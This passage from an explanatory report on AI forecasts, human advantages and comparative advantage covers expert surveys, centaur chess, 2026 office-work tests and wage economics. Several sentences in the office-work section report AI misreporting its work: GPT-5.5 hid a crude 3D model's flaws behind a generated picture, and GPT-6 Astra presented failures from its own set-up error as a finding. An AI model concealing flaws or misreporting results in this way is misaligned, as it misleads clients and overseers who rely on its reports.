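That is surprisingly late. The panel's AGI should be easier to reach than HLMI, because it doesn't have to do physical work and can cost several times more than a person. Yet the panel gave it a later date than researchers gave HLMI in 2023. This may be entirely because the panel was made up of different people. The question also required the system to be on sale, so an AI that a company kept to itself would not count.

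It also required more than half of the panel to agree that AGI existed. A forecaster therefore had to predict both the technology and her colleagues' opinion of it. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that AGI will exist by 2100, but thinks the panel has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, whether or not AGI exists. She should then answer 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The panel's 80 per cent may therefore slightly understate how likely its members think AGI is.

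The institute had already misreported the answers to a question of this sort in the panel's first report. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and cuts years of research to days or weeks. It had actually asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description when 2030 came. An expected share of votes is different from a probability, since a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that she will win.

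Yarrow Bouchard, a reader of the report, spotted the mistake, and the blogger titotal worked through its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute corrected the text, which now gives 23 per cent as the expected share of panelists. It defended the format by arguing that it can check a vote in 2030, whereas people may still be arguing then about how fast progress was. That is a reasonable defence of the question, but the answers are still in doubt, because at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question and nobody knows how many others did. The 2026 AGI question asked for a probability, so it does not repeat this error.

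The panel's 2025 forecasts differed little between the groups of experts, although people often assume that economists are sceptical about AI and that those who work in the industry are enthusiastic. Of 408 comparisons between the groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, which is not far above the number expected by chance. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the forecasts are weak evidence of whether the people closest to the newest models see things differently.

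The panel's members have slightly raised their expectations of AI. In 2025 and again in 2026, they rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards score 7 and the rise of humans scores 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. They answered half a year before METR's November assessment, and some may have changed their minds since. The summary of the panel's next survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* doesn't show whether they did, because it covers dangers such as cybercrime and mass-casualty disasters, not the date of AGI.

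### Reasons machines may be slow to learn

A forecast of 2060 could mean that machines will not be able to do the work until then, or that they will be able to do it sooner but people will be slow to let them. Only the first kind of delay affects when machines surpass people.

Physical work belongs to the first kind. Language models learned from a huge amount of existing text, but there is no comparable record of how a plasterer's hands move. A robot has to learn much of this by practicing in real time, and it may break things as it learns. Still, the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds that a machine would be able to wire a new house by about 2040.

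AI may take longer to master rare cases. A lorry driver occasionally meets a flooded underpass or a police officer waving her the wrong way up a slip road, and a machine that has learned from examples has seen few like these. Sarma and colleagues, who had language models draft most of their review and then checked it themselves, report that AI systems have often failed on problems unlike those in their training data. Researchers disagree about whether larger models will fix this, and some of the evidence dates from 2024. This matters because HLMI requires machines to be better at *every* task, and a system could handle 99 per cent of a job while humans kept an advantage in the rest.

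Long jobs also require reliability. If a machine gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and can't notice its own mistakes, it will complete a hundred-step job without error only about 37 per cent of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). People make mistakes too, but they catch many of them. Machines can also learn to check their work, so unreliability is a reason to expect AI to take longer to outperform people, but not obviously a permanent limit.

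Some researchers think current methods lack something essential. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no model of the world, no grounding in the senses and no ability to plan. Even so, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though he added that it could take much longer. Sarma and colleagues place the forecasts of the more sceptical researchers in this camp in the 2050s or later.

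A stronger version of the argument is about the feedback loop. If the missing idea requires a creative leap that current systems can't make, automating AI research will produce many small improvements but not that idea. People would have to find it, at human speed. The mathematics of 2026 makes this harder to believe, because proving the Riemann hypothesis also took new ideas. But a mathematician can tell when a proof is correct, whereas someone with a new design for an AI system may have to build it at great expense to find out whether it works.

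Training data could also run short. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the stock of good public text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers hope to replace it with AI-generated text, but it is unclear to what extent this will work.

Cost is harder to classify. HLMI has to be cheaper than people as well as better, so two forecasters who agree about everything a robot could do might still give different dates if they disagree about its price.

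### Reasons people may be slow to use them

Driverless taxis show how far use can lag behind ability. In late 2024 they made 0.27 per cent of ride-hailing trips in the United States. The median expert surveyed by LEAP in 2025 expected that share to reach 20 per cent by the end of 2030. If that forecast is right, human drivers will still be making four in five trips many years after driverless taxis began commercial service.

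Regulation is one cause of delay. A hospital may need official approval before software can diagnose patients, and it will want to know who is liable when the software is wrong. Firms have to reorganise their work around a new tool before they gain much from it, and employees or voters may resist. Sarma and colleagues use the term "economic skeptics" for people who expect such obstacles to hold back any transformation of the economy until the 2040s or later, whatever they think about the technology. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points to a related dispute between Lifland and Ege Erdil over whether large gains on tests of AI will bring equally large effects outside AI research. Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has publicly argued that AI will take several decades.

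Early studies gave the sceptics some support. In a field experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants with access to GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's range but did substantially worse on tasks outside it. METR found in 2025 that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Researchers in Denmark found that AI had hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Much better models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so the studies are weak evidence about the present, though better evidence that people misjudge how much a new tool helps them.

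None of these obstacles makes people better than AI at the work itself. If a hospital is slow to buy software that reads X-rays better than its radiologist, she keeps her job for now, but she would lose it if the hospital bought the software. Slow adoption is therefore not evidence that HLMI is far away.

In practice the two kinds of delay partly overlap. Some campaigners want governments to pause the development of advanced AI, which would hold back ability directly. Slow adoption can also hold back ability, because machines learn some jobs mainly by doing them. If regulators or nervous customers keep robots out of private homes, the robots will gather little experience of stairs, pets and unfamiliar kitchens, and will take longer to become good at housework.

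## The case that some abilities will stay human

Some people think that certain abilities will always belong only to humans, no matter how much time or money goes into developing machines. If they are right, HLMI will never arrive, and humans will keep an absolute advantage in any work that needs those abilities.

A claim that some ability will stay human can be about results or about how people reach them. "No machine will ever diagnose a rash as well as a doctor" is about results, and a trial could refute it. "No machine will ever understand a rash as a doctor does" is about how the doctor works, so it could be true even if a machine diagnosed every rash correctly. People would have an absolute advantage only if a claim about results were true.

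### Five abilities that machines might lack

An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is about to get worse before she can say what she has noticed. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up such tacit knowledge in 1966 with the line "We can know more than we can tell". If nobody can state the rules behind the nurse's judgment, the argument goes, nobody can program a machine to follow them. This assumes that a machine could match the nurse's results only by following the same rules.

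Recognising a feeling and having one are separate abilities. Software can already tell a polite smile from a real one, but nobody has shown that any machine feels anything, and perhaps none ever will. This matters mostly for how work is done, since a dying man, for example, may want company that feels for him. It would affect the results only if some work can't be done well without feeling. Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that a program could not compose like the great composers unless it had made its own way through the world and felt joy, grief and loneliness.

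The case for bodily skill rests on evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years to refine movement and sight but very little time to refine algebra. Machines therefore tend to be good at what people find hard and bad at what people find easy, a pattern called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. The argument concerns only how well the work is done, and it gives a good reason to expect plumbers to keep their advantage longer than accountants, but no reason to expect them to keep it forever.

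People also learn from very few examples. A child who has seen one giraffe will recognise the next. This ability helps when examples are scarce, as with a rare disease or a new kind of accident. It matters little when a machine can practise a million times in a simulation, especially since its owner can copy what it learned to every other machine.

Finally, somebody has to decide which problems are worth working on. A mathematician may spend ten years on a question because she suspects it will lead to others, though no rule required her to choose it. Her choice can be judged by its results, but they may take decades to appear. The choice also depends partly on what people care about, which is a matter of their wishes and not a skill.

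### Arguments for a permanent limit

The best-known argument that machines have a permanent limit comes from mathematical logic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued at length, that a computer, which can only follow its rules, could never prove such a statement about itself, while a mathematician could see that it was true. But the mathematician can see that the statement is true only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and she has no way of knowing that about a system as complicated as a modern AI model or her own brain. Even if the argument worked, it would show that humans keep an advantage in a small area of logic, not in ordinary work such as an electrician's.

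The brain is the main evidence against a permanent limit. It is a physical object that does everything people can do, so at least one kind of physical system has each of these abilities. Anyone who thinks machines can never have them needs to explain why only living tissue can. There may be such an explanation for feeling, but it is hard to think of one for wiring a house. Even if such machines are possible, people may not manage to build them within a hundred years.

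*The most dangerous idea ever is that humans will be vastly transcended*, an essay on the futurist Ross Dawson's website, describes the physicist David Deutsch's view that people are "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. They can use computers to make up for limits in memory or speed, as they have long used pencil and paper. But Deutsch also holds that brains and computers can compute the same things, so on his view a machine could understand whatever a person can. Work also depends on speed and price, so if a machine can find a proof in an afternoon that would take a person forty years, nobody will hire the person to look for proofs.

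### The line between routine and non-routine work

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane drew the most influential line between human and machine work in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line was routine, but driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque were not, because nobody could write down how people did them.

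The distinction explained the recent past well. In American data from 1960 to 1998, the industries that computerised fastest also moved fastest from routine to non-routine work. The economists' model could explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998.

It was much less useful for predicting what machines would do next. Susskind (2017), in *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics*, collects the failures. A basic driverless car appeared two years after the 2003 paper. In 2013 Autor and others wrote that taking orders in restaurants could not readily be automated, and later that year two American chains announced they were installing 100,000 tablets for ordering and payment. In 2015 Autor gave identifying a bird from a fleeting glimpse as another example, and an app could do it within months.

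In fairness, Autor and colleagues had written only that nobody could "at present" describe driving in programmable rules, and they warned in a footnote against assuming that a computer must copy everything a worker does. Some of Susskind's examples are also weaker than they look, since a restaurant tablet takes orders but doesn't carry plates, and the driverless cars of 2005 could do little on their own.

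One explanation for why the line failed is that machines can pick up tacit rules without anybody stating them. Autor, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), describes machines that learn from human examples and infer the rules people apply without understanding them. Susskind thinks this explanation is incomplete, because many machines follow their own rules, which need not resemble how people think. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, won by evaluating 200 million possible moves a second. A system that recognises skin cancer as accurately as dermatologists draws on 129,450 past cases, far more than a doctor could review in a lifetime.

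Which explanation is right affects how far machines can go. A machine that only inferred people's rules might never become much better than the people it learned from, but one that finds its own method doesn't have that limit. The chess program AlphaZero is evidence for Susskind's explanation. It learned by playing against itself rather than copying human games, and in 2017 it beat the best existing program in a hundred-game match without losing a game. Today's language models do some of each, since they learn from human writing and then by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

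Autor has become less sure what machines will be able to do. In 2014 he wrote that the difficulty of replacing people in tasks that need adaptability, common sense and creativity remained "immense". The subtitle of his 2022 review of the field, *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, ends in "vast uncertainty". The failed predictions show that people's inability to explain a skill is a poor reason to think that machines can't acquire it, though they don't prove that machines will eventually acquire every ability.

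### Chess teams of human and machine

After his defeat, Kasparov argued that a person working with a machine would still beat a machine alone, and for some years he was right. Players called such teams centaurs. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a "freestyle" tournament, which allowed any combination of people and programs. The field included grandmasters with their own computers.

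The human partner in centaur chess mainly decided which program to trust when several disagreed about a position, according to *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. He usually added little chess judgment of his own.

Whether such a partner helps depends on how often he is right when he overrules the machine. Suppose a program finds the best move in 90 out of 100 difficult positions, and its partner overrules it ten times. If he corrects seven mistakes and spoils three good moves, the team finds the best move 94 times. If a newer program finds the best move 99 times and he still overrules it ten times, he can correct at most one mistake and must spoil at least nine good moves, so the team scores 91 at best. He is still as good at chess as before, but the team would now do better if he never overruled the program, which would leave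 him with nothing to contribute.

Something like this seems to have happened in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about each move and may consult chess programs. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion, describes the change in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with twelve more wins than losses, and Edwards won a North American tournament in 1996 with nine more. When Edwards won the world title, after programs had become strong, he had two more wins than losses, and he credits "considerable fortune". The players and events were different, but margins should shrink like this if everyone has access to nearly perfect moves.

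Some players still defended teams of humans and computers. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess*, published in 2018, maintains that the strongest player in the world was still a centaur, a human working with a program, who had a library of openings he had deepened over many years. Such disputes are hard to settle from the games because the best available judge of a move is another program. For *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan redid an earlier comparison with a new program as the judge. In the first comparison, many of the human teams had used older versions of the program that judged them, which could have made their play look better than it was.

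Choosing between programs is useful again because the strongest ones now work on different principles, but Marginal Revolution reports that a program now does the choosing. The researcher Tom Zahavy, for example, suspected that a group of many different systems could make progress on chess puzzles by Penrose that ordinary programs can't solve. People still watch human players, but not because they play the best chess.

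The same pattern appears outside chess. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and used much weaker AI than today's, so they are now mostly of historical interest. If the pattern still holds, better AI should have turned some of the gains into losses.

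In late 2026 people still contribute, mainly by directing and checking AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees build tools to monitor the agents. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgment and less on technical expertise. Anthropic sells these agents and is not a typical employer, but its staff resemble the chess players who chose between programs.

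AI may take over the checking too, though it wasn't ready to in mid-2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects such as floor plans, animations and jewellery designs. The models did better work when a second AI criticised their drafts. But when the researchers had an AI judge whether a client would accept the work, it passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed only 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model of a bathroom and hid its flaws with an attractive picture from an image generator, so the judge had to open the model to notice them.

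### Office work in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, has been testing whether AI can do its employees' work. In its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), a researcher gave AI agents three of his tasks, and they failed all of them. Their rebuild of a complicated interactive website had calculation errors, and an article they wrote needed so many corrections that he would rather have started again. He was most surprised that they failed to copy a finished article from one website to another, which he finds tedious but easy. One agent couldn't select all the text, and another made up the footnotes. He gave AI even odds of rebuilding the website by late 2027, copying the finished article by mid-2028 and writing the other article by around the start of 2029.

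Epoch AI then expanded the test to six models and eleven tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models met 65 per cent of the criteria that the organisation applies to its staff. They did better on clearly defined jobs such as data analysis than on work that required judgment or picking up a style from examples. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch AI's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. At 65 per cent, a manager would still send every piece of work back. However, the testers had dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI could usually do it at the first attempt and the organisation had already begun to hand it over.

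A round in November tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness when checking work.

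These are the tasks of one small organisation, graded by its own staff. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of tasks. They drew more than 6,000 from an American government list of what people do at work, kept to those in which a language model could plausibly help, and asked workers with experience of each task to grade the results. Across all 41 models, 60 per cent of answers were good enough to use without edits, but only 27 per cent were better than an average worker's. Legal work had the lowest rate of usable answers, just under 50 per cent.

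Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from about 60 to 70 per cent. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. At that pace, a 30 per cent failure rate in summer 2025 would fall to about 15 per cent in early 2028 and to seven or eight per cent in mid-2030. Across all tasks, they project that AI will succeed 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030, or 78 to 91 per cent if the work has to be better than an average worker's. They treat this as an upper bound because it assumes that progress won't slow down. But the newest models in their data are from 2025, and METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that progress has since sped up.

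| What the test measures | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers to text tasks of 1.5 hours (Mertens and colleagues) | 60% in spring 2024 | 70% in summer 2025 |
| Freelance projects as good as a professional's (Center for AI Safety) | 2.5% | 15.8% less than a year later |
| Criteria met on Epoch AI's own work, best model (Hong) | 65% in October 2026 | 82% in November 2026 |
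| Runs of the video game Slay the Spire won by the best models (Mantell and Stewart) | few | over 90% six months later |

All of these gaps are closing within years rather than decades, but we can't infer from a rising score when it will reach the top. Models may be meeting the easy criteria first. All of the improvement in Epoch AI's test came from Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's best model scored 65 per cent in both rounds. When AI takes over part of a job, the work left for people is whatever it still can't do. Epoch AI's researcher gives the example of podcasts. Once AI writes better questions in advance, the important skill is knowing which follow-up to ask during the conversation.

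The remaining gaps are also becoming harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the newest Anthropic model "almost" AGI, meaning almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but says the trouble is no longer simple errors or invented facts.

Until recently, people's ability to learn from a few examples looked like one of their safer advantages over AI. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou reports on a test in which models play the same board game ten times. Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models are the first to improve substantially from one game to the next, and they improve almost as much as people do. But this may not carry over to work like plumbing, which apprentices learn without the written rules and clear score of a board game.

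### Cars and robots

None of these tests covers purely physical work, so we can learn very little about robots from them. Among physical skills, machines have come furthest with driving, which Autor and colleagues had used as an example of non-routine work. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic. Their makers got there partly by making the task more predictable. Autor, quoted by Susskind, likened Google's early car to "a train running on invisible tracks" because it compared its sensor readings with detailed maps prepared by hand.

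Autor and colleagues cite the economist Herbert Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. In a factory, a robot arm can fit windscreens all day because every car arrives in the same place at the same angle. Homes are less predictable, since a chair may not be where it was yesterday, and few have a robot that does any housework other than vacuuming. Engineers have built robots that can fold laundry, but a cleaner costs less and will also make the bed. The Japanese care robots that Susskind mentions, a toy seal called Paro and a talking robot called Pepper, keep elderly people company but can't lift anyone out of a bath.

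Driverless cars took about fifteen years to go from the basic versions of 2005 to paid rides without a driver. If every manual trade took that long, and engineers tackled them one at a time, they would finish only six or seven in a hundred years. In practice they would work on many trades at once, and a robot hand that could handle pipes would need little more work to handle cables. Among the human advantages that concern results, bodily skill will probably last longest, but there is no sign of a permanent barrier to automating it.

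### Mathematics and the choice of problems

The mathematical results of 2026 are the best evidence that machines can do deep and original thinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has helped to solve long-standing open problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. These results make it hard to maintain that machines cannot have tacit judgment about where a proof might lie.

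Yet GPT-6 Astra also made an elementary mistake in Epoch AI's October test. Hong and colleagues describe how it ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A competent research assistant would probably have suspected the set-up. The most likely reason for the contrast is that a computer can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of them, but nobody can automatically grade whether an experiment makes sense. Ability is uneven even between technical subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 at programming.

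These successes don't show that machines can choose good problems. Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis, and generations of mathematicians decided that it was important. Hong and colleagues found that AI can suggest promising research directions but struggles to turn them into workable experiments. There is no agreed test of whether a new question is worth asking, and its value may not become clear for decades. That makes it hard to train machines to choose well and to tell how quickly they are catching up. If any intellectual ability stays human for a long time, choosing good problems is a good candidate. But few people now earn a living by choosing problems, and a machine that could solve them in an afternoon would lose little time by choosing badly quite often.

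### Enhanced people

People might also keep up with machines by changing themselves. The essay on Dawson's website suggests they may need to connect their brains to computers and quotes a line from his 2002 book: "If machines take over the world, we will be those machines."

Whether an enhanced person's advantage would be a human one depends on what her human part contributes. Suppose a translator has an implant that sends each sentence to an AI and returns the translation to her mind. If the AI would translate just as well without her, she is like the chess player whose program no longer needs his help. The translation is the same whether it reaches her through an implant or on a screen.

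In a sense, a person with AI can never do worse than the AI alone, because she can always pass on its answers unchanged. If the definition of HLMI allowed its "human workers" to use AI, machines could therefore never be better than them at anything, only cheaper. That wouldn't help the workers much, since an employer would have little reason to pay someone to forward the AI's answers. Their advantage would come from having access to the AI, and anyone else with that access would share it.

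Gene editing or drugs could make people more intelligent or dexterous, and that advantage would be human in the ordinary sense, but it would probably come too slowly. A child born in 2027 with improved genes would start work in the late 2040s, while AI companies release better models every few months. Biology also sets limits. The fastest nerve signals travel at a little over a hundred metres a second, while signals in a computer travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

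Someone might go further and replace her brain, part by part, with faster hardware. She could then keep pace with any machine, because she would be a machine herself. Philosophers disagree about whether she would still be the same person. Even if she were, she would have kept her advantage by giving up the biology that made her human, and people who still had biological brains would be no better at anything than before.

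## The case from comparative advantage

Even if machines become better than people at every task, people could still have a comparative advantage in some of them, just as a kitchen porter can have one in washing dishes when the head chef is better at every job in the kitchen. Some economists expect people to keep working after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for this reason. The principle is sound, but it falls far short of guaranteeing everyone a good job.

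### Ricardo's principle

The British economist David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817, in an argument about foreign trade. He imagined two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is a fifth better at hats and a third better at shoes, so both men gain if he makes only shoes and the other makes hats. The same applies to countries. In a passage that the economics website Econlib reprints, Portugal needs 90 men to make cloth that takes 100 men in England. Portugal still does better to buy English cloth, because Portuguese workers have a larger lead in making wine.

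Recent models of automation replace the two countries with people and machines. Once wages and the price of machines have adjusted, it can be efficient to leave some tasks to people even if machines are better at all of them, because leaving workers idle wastes what they could have produced. Susskind calls this a general equilibrium limit on automation, and warns that the wage for those tasks may be too low to live on.

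### Smith's argument

The best-known version of the argument as applied to AI comes from the economics blogger Noah Smith. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), he accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs because compute is always finite and people don't need any to work.

In Smith's example, an AI could use the same amount of compute to produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same appointment. If the AI sees the patient, society gains $1,000 of medical care but loses $2,000 of engineering. Society is better off if the human doctor sees the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it. Smith adds that AI could make society so rich that people would happily pay $2,000 for an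 appointment or $300 for a haircut.

Many readers took this as a promise of good jobs. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed that he had called such a future possible, not certain. It depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on data centres' use of land and energy. He now favours some such restriction.

### Designs and meals

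A simple example shows both why people would have work and how little it might pay. Suppose an AI and a person can each draw up designs or cook. An hour of AI time means an hour's use of a fixed amount of compute.

| | Designs in an hour | Or meals in an hour | Cost of one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 designs |
| Human | 1 | 2 | half a design |

Suppose a human can make one design or cook two meals in an hour, while an AI can make 100 designs or cook 20 meals. The AI gives up five designs for each meal it cooks, but the human gives up only half a design. Both sides therefore gain if the human cooks and trades meals for designs at any rate between half a design and five designs per meal. At two designs per meal, the human gets four designs for an hour's cooking instead of making one. The AI's owner gives up four designs for the two meals instead of ten, so together they gain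 nine designs.

Her pay has a ceiling, however. The AI could cook her two meals in a tenth of an hour, so nobody will pay her more than a tenth of an hour of AI time costs:

highest hourly wage = (human output ÷ AI output at the same task) × price of an AI hour

Suppose an AI produces ten times as much per hour as a human worker when cooking, and a hundred times as much when designing. If an hour of the AI's time is worth $1,000, she can earn up to $100 an hour by cooking. If it is worth $1, she can earn at most 10 cents an hour, even though she cooks as well as before. She still has the comparative advantage in cooking, but that only means cooking pays her better than designing, which would pay at most one cent an hour.

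A wage of 10 cents may not be as bad as it sounds. If an hour of AI labour costs $1, the labour in an AI-cooked meal costs five cents, so her hour still pays for the cooking of two meals. But she can't count on everything else becoming cheaper too, because the ingredients need farmland and her flat stands on land that other people may want.

The ceiling also applies to Smith's doctor. Her appointments produce a fifth as much value as the AI's. If compute became so plentiful that an hour of the AI's time cost $100, patients would have little reason to pay more than $20 for an hour of hers.

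### Copying AI

One objection is that AI time may not stay scarce, because anyone with the software can run more copies of it. A reader's comment on *What About The Horses?*, an essay that defends the value of human labour, estimates that producing a new human worker takes about twenty years and $300,000, while starting a new AI worker takes about twenty minutes. In *Organizing Intelligence*, an economic model from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that skilled people earn a premium because they are scarce, and that this premium disappears if a company can copy the same skill for the cost of the compute.

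AI software can be copied, but the copies still need chips to run on. A thousand new AI workers on the same chips have to share them, so compute could remain scarce even after skill became abundant. Smith also argues that opportunity cost would still matter however much compute there was, because more AI makes society richer, a richer society wants more things, and the value of AI's best uses goes up.

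The opportunity cost would never reach zero, as he says, but it could still fall too low to support good wages. The price of an AI hour depends on the least valuable job that AI still does, not on the most valuable one. If there is enough compute to design every power station and test every drug that people want, with plenty left over for cooking, an hour of AI time costs no more than an extra hour of AI cooking is worth, however valuable the drugs are. Computing has become vastly cheaper over the past half-century even though people kept finding more valuable uses for it.

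A high price would also encourage companies to build more chips. Smith doubts this would be easy, and cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, a March 2024 email exchange, Newman replied that a growing economy could still afford more factories, and could keep building the older kind if the newest became too expensive. Smith agreed. Factories take years to build, so a shortage of compute could protect wages for some time. It is much harder to see why the shortage would last a century unless governments enforced it.

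### Land and energy

People don't need chips to survive, but they do need food, heat and housing. If a field or a power station earns more when used for AI than when used to supply people, the AI's owners will be able to outbid them for it. Smith considers this the main danger, and allows that AI could push up the price of energy until people could no longer afford fuel or even food.

He points out that similar things have happened. Farm businesses take most of the water in the Colorado River, which has sometimes left nearby households short. In late nineteenth-century India, growing crops for sale is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. In both cases, richer buyers far away took resources that local people needed.

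A cook outperformed by AI can live on a very low money wage if AI makes everything she buys cheap. But an acre of solar panels for a data centre can't also grow wheat. If the land is worth more under panels than under wheat, bread may become more expensive even as the baker's labour gets cheaper. Whether the cook can live on her wage therefore depends on how much land and energy AI uses, as well as on how well it cooks.

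Smith replies that chips, rather than energy, may limit AI, and that governments would probably step in before people starved. They could tax AI's owners or cap data centres' electricity use. Both replies are plausible, but Newman points out in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* that the second is about politics. It relies on voters, rather than trade, to protect people.

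### The cost of working with people

Ricardo's example leaves out the costs of trading, such as finding the worker, explaining the job, agreeing on a price and checking the result. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei thinks that if AI becomes thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny such costs could make trading with people pointless.

In the example, an hour of the cook's work saves six minutes of AI time. If instructing her and tasting the food takes seven minutes of AI time, the owner loses by hiring her, even if she works for nothing. If the AI were a thousand times faster than she is at her best task, the limit would be 3.6 seconds of supervision for each hour she worked.

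People can also waste materials. Suppose the ingredients for a meal cost $3 and the cook burns one meal in twenty more than the AI would. At two meals an hour, she wastes an average of 30 cents of food. If AI time costs $1 an hour, an hour of her work saves only 10 cents of AI time, so the restaurant would lose money even if she worked for free. Newman notes that few patients would choose a cheaper surgeon with a lower success rate, and few firms would hire a delivery driver who crashes more often.

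A reader replying to Newman argues that people would get the work anyway, because AI would be busy with things like fusion research and its time would be very expensive. That is a good answer only if AI time is expensive, and people would most need the argument to hold when it is cheap. A better reply is that instructions don't have to be frequent. A gardener who has looked after the same garden for ten years needs very few, and his employer may notice a mistake just by looking out of the window.

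In one economic model, the time needed to check work can also override comparative advantage entirely. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps, each done by either a person or AI. When AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last one. In one example with three steps, taken separately, the first two require less worker time if a person does them, and the third requires less if AI does it. Dividing the work that way takes 35.4 units of worker time. Giving AI all three steps takes only 15.6, even though AI gets the whole series right only about one time in four and has to keep trying. The second step therefore goes to AI, although a person could do it in about half the worker time needed to have AI do that step alone and check the result.

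Demirer and colleagues find signs of this in how AI is currently used. AI is more likely to do a given kind of step in jobs where it also does the steps on either side. The pattern fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since neighbouring steps might suit AI for other reasons. Their model counts only the workers' time and treats AI as free to run, although they argue that a charge for each use wouldn't remove the effect. The model also assumes that a person does the final check, which AI would do better and more cheaply after HLMI.

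Workers also need time to move into whatever job has become their comparative advantage. Smith imagines that AI takes over medicine, medical schools wither, and ten years later AI becomes so valuable elsewhere that society wants human doctors again.

### Why trade did not save the horses

In 1966 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers facing new technology to horses, which had lost nearly all their work to engines. Horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, so their fate counts against the claim that comparative advantage guarantees a living.

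*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an online essay, uses a simple example to explain what went wrong for horses. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul five ton-miles (five tons for one mile, or the equivalent), while a tractor can plough five acres or haul fifty ton-miles. Ploughing an acre therefore means giving up five ton-miles of haulage with the horse and ten with the tractor, which gives the horse the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who has both should plough an acre with the horse and haul an extra ten ton-miles with the tractor. But keeping the horse is worthwhile only if those ten ton-miles earn more than the horse costs to keep.

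By 1960 the number of horses in the United States had fallen 85 per cent from its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, which made horses cheaper to feed, but they still needed stables, vets and the farmer's time.

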